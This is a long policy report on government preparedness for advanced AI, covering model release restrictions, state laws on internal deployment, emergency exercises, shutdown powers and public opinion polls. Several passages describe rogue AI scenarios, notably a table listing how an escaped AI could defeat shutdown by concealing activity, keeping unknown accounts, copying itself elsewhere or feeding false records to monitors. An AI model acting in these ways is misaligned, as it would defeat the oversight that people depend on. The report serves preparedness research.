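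The policy has also been hard to predict. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) lists three changes of course in about a month: Trump delayed the order, issued a weaker one that ruled out licensing, and then restricted two models in a way that critics compared to licensing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile. People also disagree about the reason for the restrictions. Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some blame Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission, while others see a continuation of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

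Other developers seem to have taken note. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. Conner argues that complying with such a request was hardly voluntary when a competitor had just lost two products. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it could not have known what would happen if it refused.

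Unpredictable rules make it difficult to prepare. A developer that knew which test results would lead to a restriction could fix the model before releasing it, and a hospital could arrange a backup for software it might lose overnight. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June decision for coming after the release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

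Few of these critics oppose the power itself. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with fair and transparent procedures, and Conner suggests a temporary power that courts could review. Members of Congress have introduced bills on such powers and one that would ban superintelligence outright.

### Laws on internal use

The American framework also has a gap. The 30 days of government access come before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", so the government might never see a model that stays inside the company. The think tank IAPS urged officials to include such models, because companies may choose to keep very capable ones for their own use. A review that applies only to releases gives companies another reason to keep models internal. IAPS also wanted the tests to cover biological weapons and automated AI research as well as hacking.

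The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. The same month, Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state regulation of AI, though it cannot repeal state laws. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two state laws with the European rules.

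Under both state laws, large frontier developers must publish a document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also publish a report before they release a new model. The other main requirements are:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
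| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register with the state | No | Yes, every two years |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | No |
| Independent check of what developers report | No | No |

These laws cover internal use more fully than most, but Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses. A developer has to review its risk assessment before it uses a new model "extensively" inside the company, yet neither law defines the word. It presumably covers ten thousand AI agents running experiments day and night but might not cover fifty engineers trying out a model for a week. The company is the first to judge whether its use is extensive.

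Models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company may have had no duty to tell anyone because each change was small. The next quarterly summary should mention the improvement, but the state receives only the company's description and not the test results behind it, so officials have little means of checking it.

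The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, has a similar gap. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release it. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act itself covers most internal models, because it applies to systems a company puts into service "for own use", but this interpretation is untested.

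Regulators often have the power to demand more information, but they need to know what to ask for. They may not know that an internal model exists, because it doesn't attract the reviews, complaints and outside research that a model on sale does. New York's register helps them identify developers but does not list their internal models. Regulators in other dangerous industries do not depend on such clues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must send the government their trial plans before testing begins. METR's staff have had comparable access at Anthropic, but only because the company invited them.

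Regulating internal use too strictly could slow down research, including useful safety research, because researchers constantly modify models to see what happens and might have to report each change. Companies might also send so many reports that officials missed the important ones. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the line between research and use is hard to draw, because an AI system that helps engineers write code also provides data for its own improvement.

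The reporting deadlines are adequate for the present pace of AI but would be too long in an intelligence explosion. If AI advanced ten times faster, it would make about five months of progress, at today's pace, in the 15 days California allows for reporting an incident. It would make a month's worth in New York's 72 hours, and two and a half years' worth in the three months between summaries of internal use. By the time officials read these reports, the company would have long since replaced the systems they described.

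### Who can test the models?

Faster reports would help only if somebody in government could understand them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. It recommended giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, more funding and a clear role as the lead agency on AI risks. It also recommended that officials plan and practise for AI emergencies.

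The June order gave CAISI less than that. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, and CAISI's parent agency is one of several that take part in consultations. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, but it has no special expertise in whether a model could help make a virus or take over AI research.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have people who can test frontier models. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. After the government restricted the model, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI's testers had examined Amazon's report before the restrictions, they might have prevented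 much of the dispute, although this would have taken some time.

Companies can also add staff much faster than governments can. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. The June order gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand the ways agencies hire cybersecurity specialists. The specialists would come later, and agencies would be competing with frontier developers for many of the same people.

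Governments partly make up for this with the companies' own resources. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to provide substantial computing power for their research. This improves testing quickly, and the engineers who built a model know best where to look for its faults. But a testing body that relies on a developer's staff and chips is in a weak position if the developer stops cooperating. CNAS warned that voluntary arrangements were likely to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness, and advised the government to prepare compulsory testing in case those arrangements failed.

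The June restrictions also hindered the people best able to help. Some of the employees who built and maintain the two models are foreign nationals, and they lost access for two weeks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, they regained access to Mythos 5 only with the partial approval of 26 June. As written, the ban also covered the British testers who had helped examine Fable 5 before its release.

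### International agreements

Countries need to act together, because a developer that one government restricts may have competitors elsewhere. International agreements usually take longer than national laws. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

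Part of the reason is that the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The countries developing the weapons also have the most to lose from a ban. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Talks on superintelligence would probably face the same difficulty, since the countries closest to building it would have to hold back.

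Treaties do not always take this long. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents that September, and it came into force in October. This was possible because everyone had just seen the danger and the treaty only required countries to notify one another of accidents, not to give up nuclear power. A similar agreement to report serious AI incidents might be feasible within months, but a limit on AI development would be much harder to negotiate.

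Britain is now trying something between the two. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

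One advantage of the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. But its declarations are not legally binding, so each country would still have to turn the compact into its own rules. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If leaders agreed on the compact in late 2027, only a few months would remain before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

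## Do governments have emergency plans, and have they been tested?

An emergency plan can shorten R, the time society needs to respond, by letting officials make many decisions before an emergency instead of during it. Suppose a company's engineers discover one night that an AI system has copied itself to computers in three other countries. They need a number to call and an official who understands them. A minister or agency must be able to declare an emergency, and should already know how serious an incident has to be to justify declaring one. Somebody needs the legal power to order data centres and internet providers to disconnect the system. Somebody has to tell the public what to do, and somebody else has to assure other governments that the strange traffic on their networks is not a deliberate attack.

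In February 2026, China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). Elsewhere, the best evidence of how governments would respond comes from exercises in which people act out an emergency.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs a large series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported that the team had held 52 sessions over the previous year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. They totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

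The players typically act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the US president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and takes them through two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs them on the crisis, usually with worse news in the second, and they then ask questions, discuss options and recommend a response.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents, which do not communicate, have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

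*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. In all of them, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

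The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They doubted that the government could do much of this. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Most people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model work for private companies. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, which officials would need to organise a response. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

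Some of these wishes conflict. In every session, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence. That work needs data centres, which other players might have wanted to isolate.

Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are also making "day after" plans, including for a public revolt.

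### Exercises in Europe

In table-top exercises, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had trouble deciding whether they faced an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sessions, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would amount to a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

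The imaginary government had also funded FlowGPT's developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and damaging that company. The players could not test the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

In the second turn, a competitor publicly released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so anyone could download and run it. The government could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but criminals no longer needed FlowGPT.

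### What can role-play show?

Exercises like these are useful for exposing unsettled questions. If experienced officials repeatedly ask who can shut down a network of robots and nobody knows, the government should find out, even if a robot insurgency is very unlikely. But an exercise cannot show how likely the crisis is or whether a proposed response would work. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

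The results of an exercise also depend heavily on how its scenario is written. RAND's scenario had the rogue agents spread across the world's networks within a week, and many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They would probably have given more hopeful advice if the agents had reached only two data centres.

The choice of players matters too. Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In one session, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. They may have raised good questions, but their choices are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Even ministers might behave differently in an exercise than in a real crisis, with lives and their own careers at stake.

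RAND may run the scenario again and give players some of the tools that were missing, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If players with a tool reached agreement much sooner than players without it, that would be some evidence that the tool was worth building.

A tabletop exercise also cannot test equipment. A government has to hold a drill at a real data centre to learn whether the night staff would obey an order to disconnect and how long it would take them.

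### Who could pull the plug?

RAND's players were right to doubt that the US government could shut systems down quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that has escaped control, and how each could fail:

| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the business using the AI | The AI conceals what it is doing |
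| Disconnect the AI or cancel its passwords | The developer or a cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | The data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach them |
| Force internet companies to cut the building off | Several private companies | They miss one connection |
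| Cut the electricity | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

In June, the government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off within hours because Anthropic controlled both models and complied. Colgan and colleagues describe a harder case. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extort money from them. The agent sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring reveals nothing. The original developer cannot switch the agent off because it has no control over the adapted version.

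Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully stop an AI system quickly by cutting its power. If private companies would not act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even then, cutting the power might achieve nothing, since data centres in two recent cases kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

The legal problem matters most with a moderately dangerous system like this one. In a catastrophe, officials might disregard the law. If an AI could move to new computers faster than officials could find it, cutting the power would probably fail even with full legal authority. The AI could be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller sites could host a copy.

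Politicians have started to ask for powers to shut down AI systems. In September, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency measures such as an AI "kill switch" (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In one week of November, California and Congress put forward proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, but none had become law by 23 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals do not define what would trigger a shutdown. In October, Colgan and colleagues had complained that existing proposals covered who should decide to stop an AI system but neglected how to stop it.

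### Gaps that researchers have identified

Researchers pointed out most of these problems before the exercises began. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would deal with an AI that escaped control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who got around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, AI makes a company's research ten times faster, and tests suggest that the newest system is nearly able to deceive its overseers. Several employees are worried, but they do not know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously.

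A year later, governments still had no reliable way to detect such an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, although models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

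Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, the same gap that later delayed the European officials. If an AI agent creates one unauthorised account, then ten, then a thousand, each step may look like a slightly larger version of a routine security problem. Without a threshold, officials might never find an obvious moment to declare an emergency.

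Containment was a further weakness. Firewalls and software that detects malicious programs are essential, but Somani and colleagues warn that these may not stop an advanced AI, and that containment could fail completely if the AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed. They want developers to prepare quick containment measures and rehearse them. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for responding to a loss of control, found extensive research on preventing one but very little on what to do afterwards.

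CNAS's November 2025 recommendations focused on coordination. They included a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council. AI companies would help update the government's cyber-incident playbooks and take part in regular exercises, and investigators would review every serious incident. CNAS also wanted the United States to discuss emergency response with its adversaries.

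CNAS also made an economic case for this work. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades, and a badly handled AI disaster could do the same to AI. This argument may persuade politicians who dislike regulation, because it gives them a reason to prepare even if they want AI to advance as fast as possible.

The US government has done some of this. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two exercises that the federal cybersecurity agency held with industry. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for AI security incidents. Compared with what Wasil and colleagues recommended, however, progress has been patchy:

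| Recommended in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors stationed inside AI companies | Private evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' agreement |
| Government contacts for worried employees | Legal protection for some employees in California |
| Clear roles for each agency | The NSA decides which models count as capable enough at hacking for early government testing |
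| Plans with agreed triggers | Proposals for shutdown powers, with undefined triggers |
| Regular emergency drills | Tabletop exercises, mostly about cyberattacks |
| Fast communication with other countries | Britain is seeking an international agreement through the G20 |

The NSA's role concerns a model's release and does not establish who would be in charge if an AI escaped. The exercises with industry were also about security incidents, the kind of AI emergency that existing agencies understand best.

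### National plans

China added AI security to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, alongside hazards such as earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines also define severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. Agreeing on severity levels in advance can shorten arguments about whether an event is serious, which delayed the European players. But a written plan doesn't show that officials have rehearsed it or that local governments could carry it out.

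Australia chose to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that officials might then fall back on their plan for cyberattacks. That plan defines an incident as harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems. A chatbot that coached somebody through making a biological weapon would not meet this definition, because it would be working normally and nobody would have broken into it. The wrong minister might then lead the response, advised by the wrong experts.

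An AI plan would involve developers and data centre operators, most of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency agencies. It would also specify who could restrict access to a model, return a service to an earlier version or isolate a system. These measures can also do harm, so whoever switches off a model would first need to know whether, for example, a hospital uses it to schedule operations.

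The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government warned that such an incident could develop "quicker and wider" than those that governments are designed to handle. The government will also look at how organisations could report near misses, and may change a cybersecurity bill to cover the risk of losing control of AI. The announcement came almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face and mostly described work that had only just begun.

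In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on future AI scenarios with a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of the exercise, recommends that governments immediately assess the most difficult scenarios.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two US House committees played the US government in a simulated crisis with China. Their opponent was an AI agent that the think tank had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The exercise gave legislators useful practice, but they would not run the response to a real attack. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to an AI emergency, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an American AI company,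 followed by signs of foreign interference.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

National plans are of limited use if the AI is running in another country. The European players found international negotiations too slow during the crisis, and RAND's American players wanted an established back channel to China. Chatham House recommends that countries draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will.

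Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to accept it, so they did not have to start from scratch.

For AI, Chatham House suggests that negotiators first agree on the main obligations, technical terms and methods of enforcement. The rest of the agreement should consist of separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis. For example, a part on engineered viruses might require countries to share samples, and one on rogue AI agents might require them to disconnect infected data centres. Chatham House also suggests relying on existing enforcement bodies as far as possible, because a new inspectorate would take too long to set up.

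Countries may find it easier to agree on a draft than on a treaty, since a draft does not bind anyone. They could postpone the most divisive questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up. But those questions often delay treaties, and a crisis would make some of them harder to settle. If an American AI system had just shut down Chinese power stations, China might refuse terms that its diplomats had found reasonable a year earlier. Chatham House accepts that whether countries use any draft would depend on political will at the time.

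The comparison with refrigerants is also imperfect, because the gases did not change while the draft waited. A draft on AI could be out of date within a year, so officials would have to keep revising it. Governments might still need weeks to approve an up-to-date draft, but the agents in RAND's scenario spread around the world in a week.

Other arrangements can work without a new agreement. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for their leaders to use in an emergency. International bodies can also prepare within their existing mandates. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to market shocks caused by AI.

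### What if the emergency is a different one?

Plans and drafts may address the wrong emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND sessions in which 119 participants faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-designed virus. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. The Robot Insurgency players had asked for ways to shut down machines, which would do nothing against a virus already spreading among people.

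In a third scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and asks the government for help. According to Girven, players in six sessions needed a credible way to check such technical claims. A government that had prepared only for cyberattacks might have no experts ready to examine the company's system.

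But some preparations are useful in many emergencies. Being able to analyze an AI model quickly would help officials identify a rogue agent, judge whether a chatbot had helped design a virus, or check a company's claim to have built AGI. Up-to-date contacts at AI companies would help with all three. Governments could develop these shared capabilities first, then write short supplements for particular dangers. This is roughly what Chatham House means by agreements made of separate parts.

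Chatham House also wants some emergency powers to take effect automatically once an incident meets conditions set in advance. This would save the time that the European players lost in debate, but false alarms could be disruptive. Suppose officials check 20 AI models every day and one in every 1,000 checks gives a false alarm. They would carry out 7,300 checks a year and get about seven false alarms. If each one shut down a model that hospitals and banks relied on, the government would soon abandon the system.

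Officials could instead automate only the less disruptive steps. After an alarm, the developer might immediately have to answer questions and preserve its records, while a named official would have to approve a shutdown. Chatham House wants courts to be able to review such powers. A court could review a shutdown a day or two later, so that the review did not delay the response.

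## What does the public understand about superintelligence, and what does it want?

An elected government would find it easier to shut down a widely used AI model, or to slow AI development for years, if the public supported it. A shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and many people's work, and a slowdown would delay some of AI's benefits. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. It is much less clear how many of them are thinking of superintelligence, or know how soon some researchers expect it.

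Nearly all the detailed polling is American. The most reliable polls use probability samples, which means the pollster selects people at random, usually from a list of home addresses. Cheaper polls often recruit volunteers online and then weight their answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot fully correct for whatever made people volunteer.

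### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited when Pew first asked in 2021. That share had already reached 50% by June 2025, so it barely changed during a year of very rapid progress in AI. People in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed are less concerned.

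The public's specific worries are mostly about everyday matters. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy over the next ten years, and 58% expected the same for jobs. But in the spring, 57% had expected it to help medical research.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A law protecting drivers' jobs would address that concern without affecting superintelligence. Public support for slowing AI may therefore come partly from worries about jobs rather than about superintelligence.

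Many people worry about catastrophe when pollsters raise it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in a YouGov (2026) poll of Americans, only 22% agreed with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

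These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned but should reject Yudkowsky's claim. The Quinnipiac poll doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them, nor does YouGov's show that three-quarters think AI is safe. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own.

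### When do people expect superintelligence?

Fewer polls cover timing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn. Very few thought that people would never develop expert-level or superhuman AI. Respondents generally expected superhuman AI to take much longer than expert-level AI, and few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to it.

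So most of the public did not expect an intelligence explosion. They may be right, but voters who think they have decades will be less willing to pay for preparations now. Expectations may have changed in the year since the survey. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### Whom do people trust?

Most Americans have little trust in the government or companies to handle AI well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. According to *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026), 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. When Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, 74% expressed little or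 no trust in them and only 3% expressed a lot.

Neither political party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

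People think AI companies have some good aims. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought the companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but two-thirds doubt that the government can regulate AI at all. This is a problem for readiness, because in an emergency, an official who ordered a shutdown would start with little credibility, and so would a company that said the danger had passed.

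### How the wording changes the answer

Pew and AP-NORC both asked whether AI was developing too fast, and found nearly the same majority:

| | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

The polls differ more on the other answers. In AP-NORC's poll, 35% chose "about right" or "too slow", compared with 21% in Pew's, where people could also say they were not sure. Some people without an opinion probably choose "about right" when "not sure" isn't an option. The seven months between the polls could also explain part of the gap. In a May poll by the Economist and YouGov, which uses a volunteer panel, 71% chose "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

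Support for stopping AI development varies far more between polls. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI was safe. When Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of people chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down.

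The difference probably comes mostly from that middle option. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many of them must have endorsed both that and a pause. Quinnipiac made people choose, and most of those who disliked the present pace preferred slowing down to stopping. The institute's figure suggests that many people would accept a pause if somebody proposed one, but it overstates how many prefer it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came to much the same conclusion as Quinnipiac in September, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

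Campaigners sometimes put their argument into the survey question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be dangerous in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Given those examples, 63% said yes. The 20% who were still unsure are more surprising, because almost any powerful technology could be dangerous in somebody's hands.

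Neutral pollsters can also get lopsided results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people will say they oppose being careful, but the other option included the usual argument for speed, and only a fifth chose it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults consider competing with China a high priority for AI policy. President Trump has cited that competition as his reason for resisting a slowdown.

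Campaigners' and neutral pollsters' results are closer on regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support is lower when people have to weigh strict rules against an alternative. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

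International cooperation on AI also looks less popular when people have to choose. In 2025, Gallup found majorities in favour of developing AI with other countries. But when Fox News asked voters this May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone, they split 51% to 49%. A president who negotiated a verified pause with China could not count on overwhelming support.

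Some polls have covered superintelligence itself. In a September Data for Progress survey reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters supported a congressional proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a Bryson Gillette study a month later found just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both polls found majority opposition to superintelligence, but the exact level of support for a ban is unknown.

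Most of these questions ask people to give up very little. Data centres affect people's own towns, so opinion on them is a better guide to how the public behaves when an issue becomes concrete. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people in early spring and again in summer. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while their view of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. Public opinion can evidently shift within months when people can see what they are objecting to, but an intelligence explosion inside a company's computers might not be visible to them until late.

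### What people know about AI

Opinions about AI are fairly stable. Annenberg measured how closely each person's two answers to the same question matched, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Answers about AI's expected effect on the country scored 0.64, about the same as for how often people said they used AI, so people were not answering at random. But people can hold stable opinions while knowing very little, and pollsters have mostly asked them to rate their own knowledge.

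In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 56% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll were confident they could tell a real video from one made by AI. Neither poll tested whether these self-assessments were accurate.

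Other answers suggest that this knowledge has limits. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a third of adults were unsure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction.

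Gallup's question about what AI can do comes closest to testing the public's understanding. In 2026, people still rated AI as worse than humans at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice, though fewer did so than in 2023. Morris (2026), in *VET*, points out that driverless taxis have better safety records than human drivers and that the public often misunderstands this. But the people Gallup surveyed may not all have been wrong, because driverless taxis work only in certain cities, and someone in rural Montana could reasonably think that a person drives better there.

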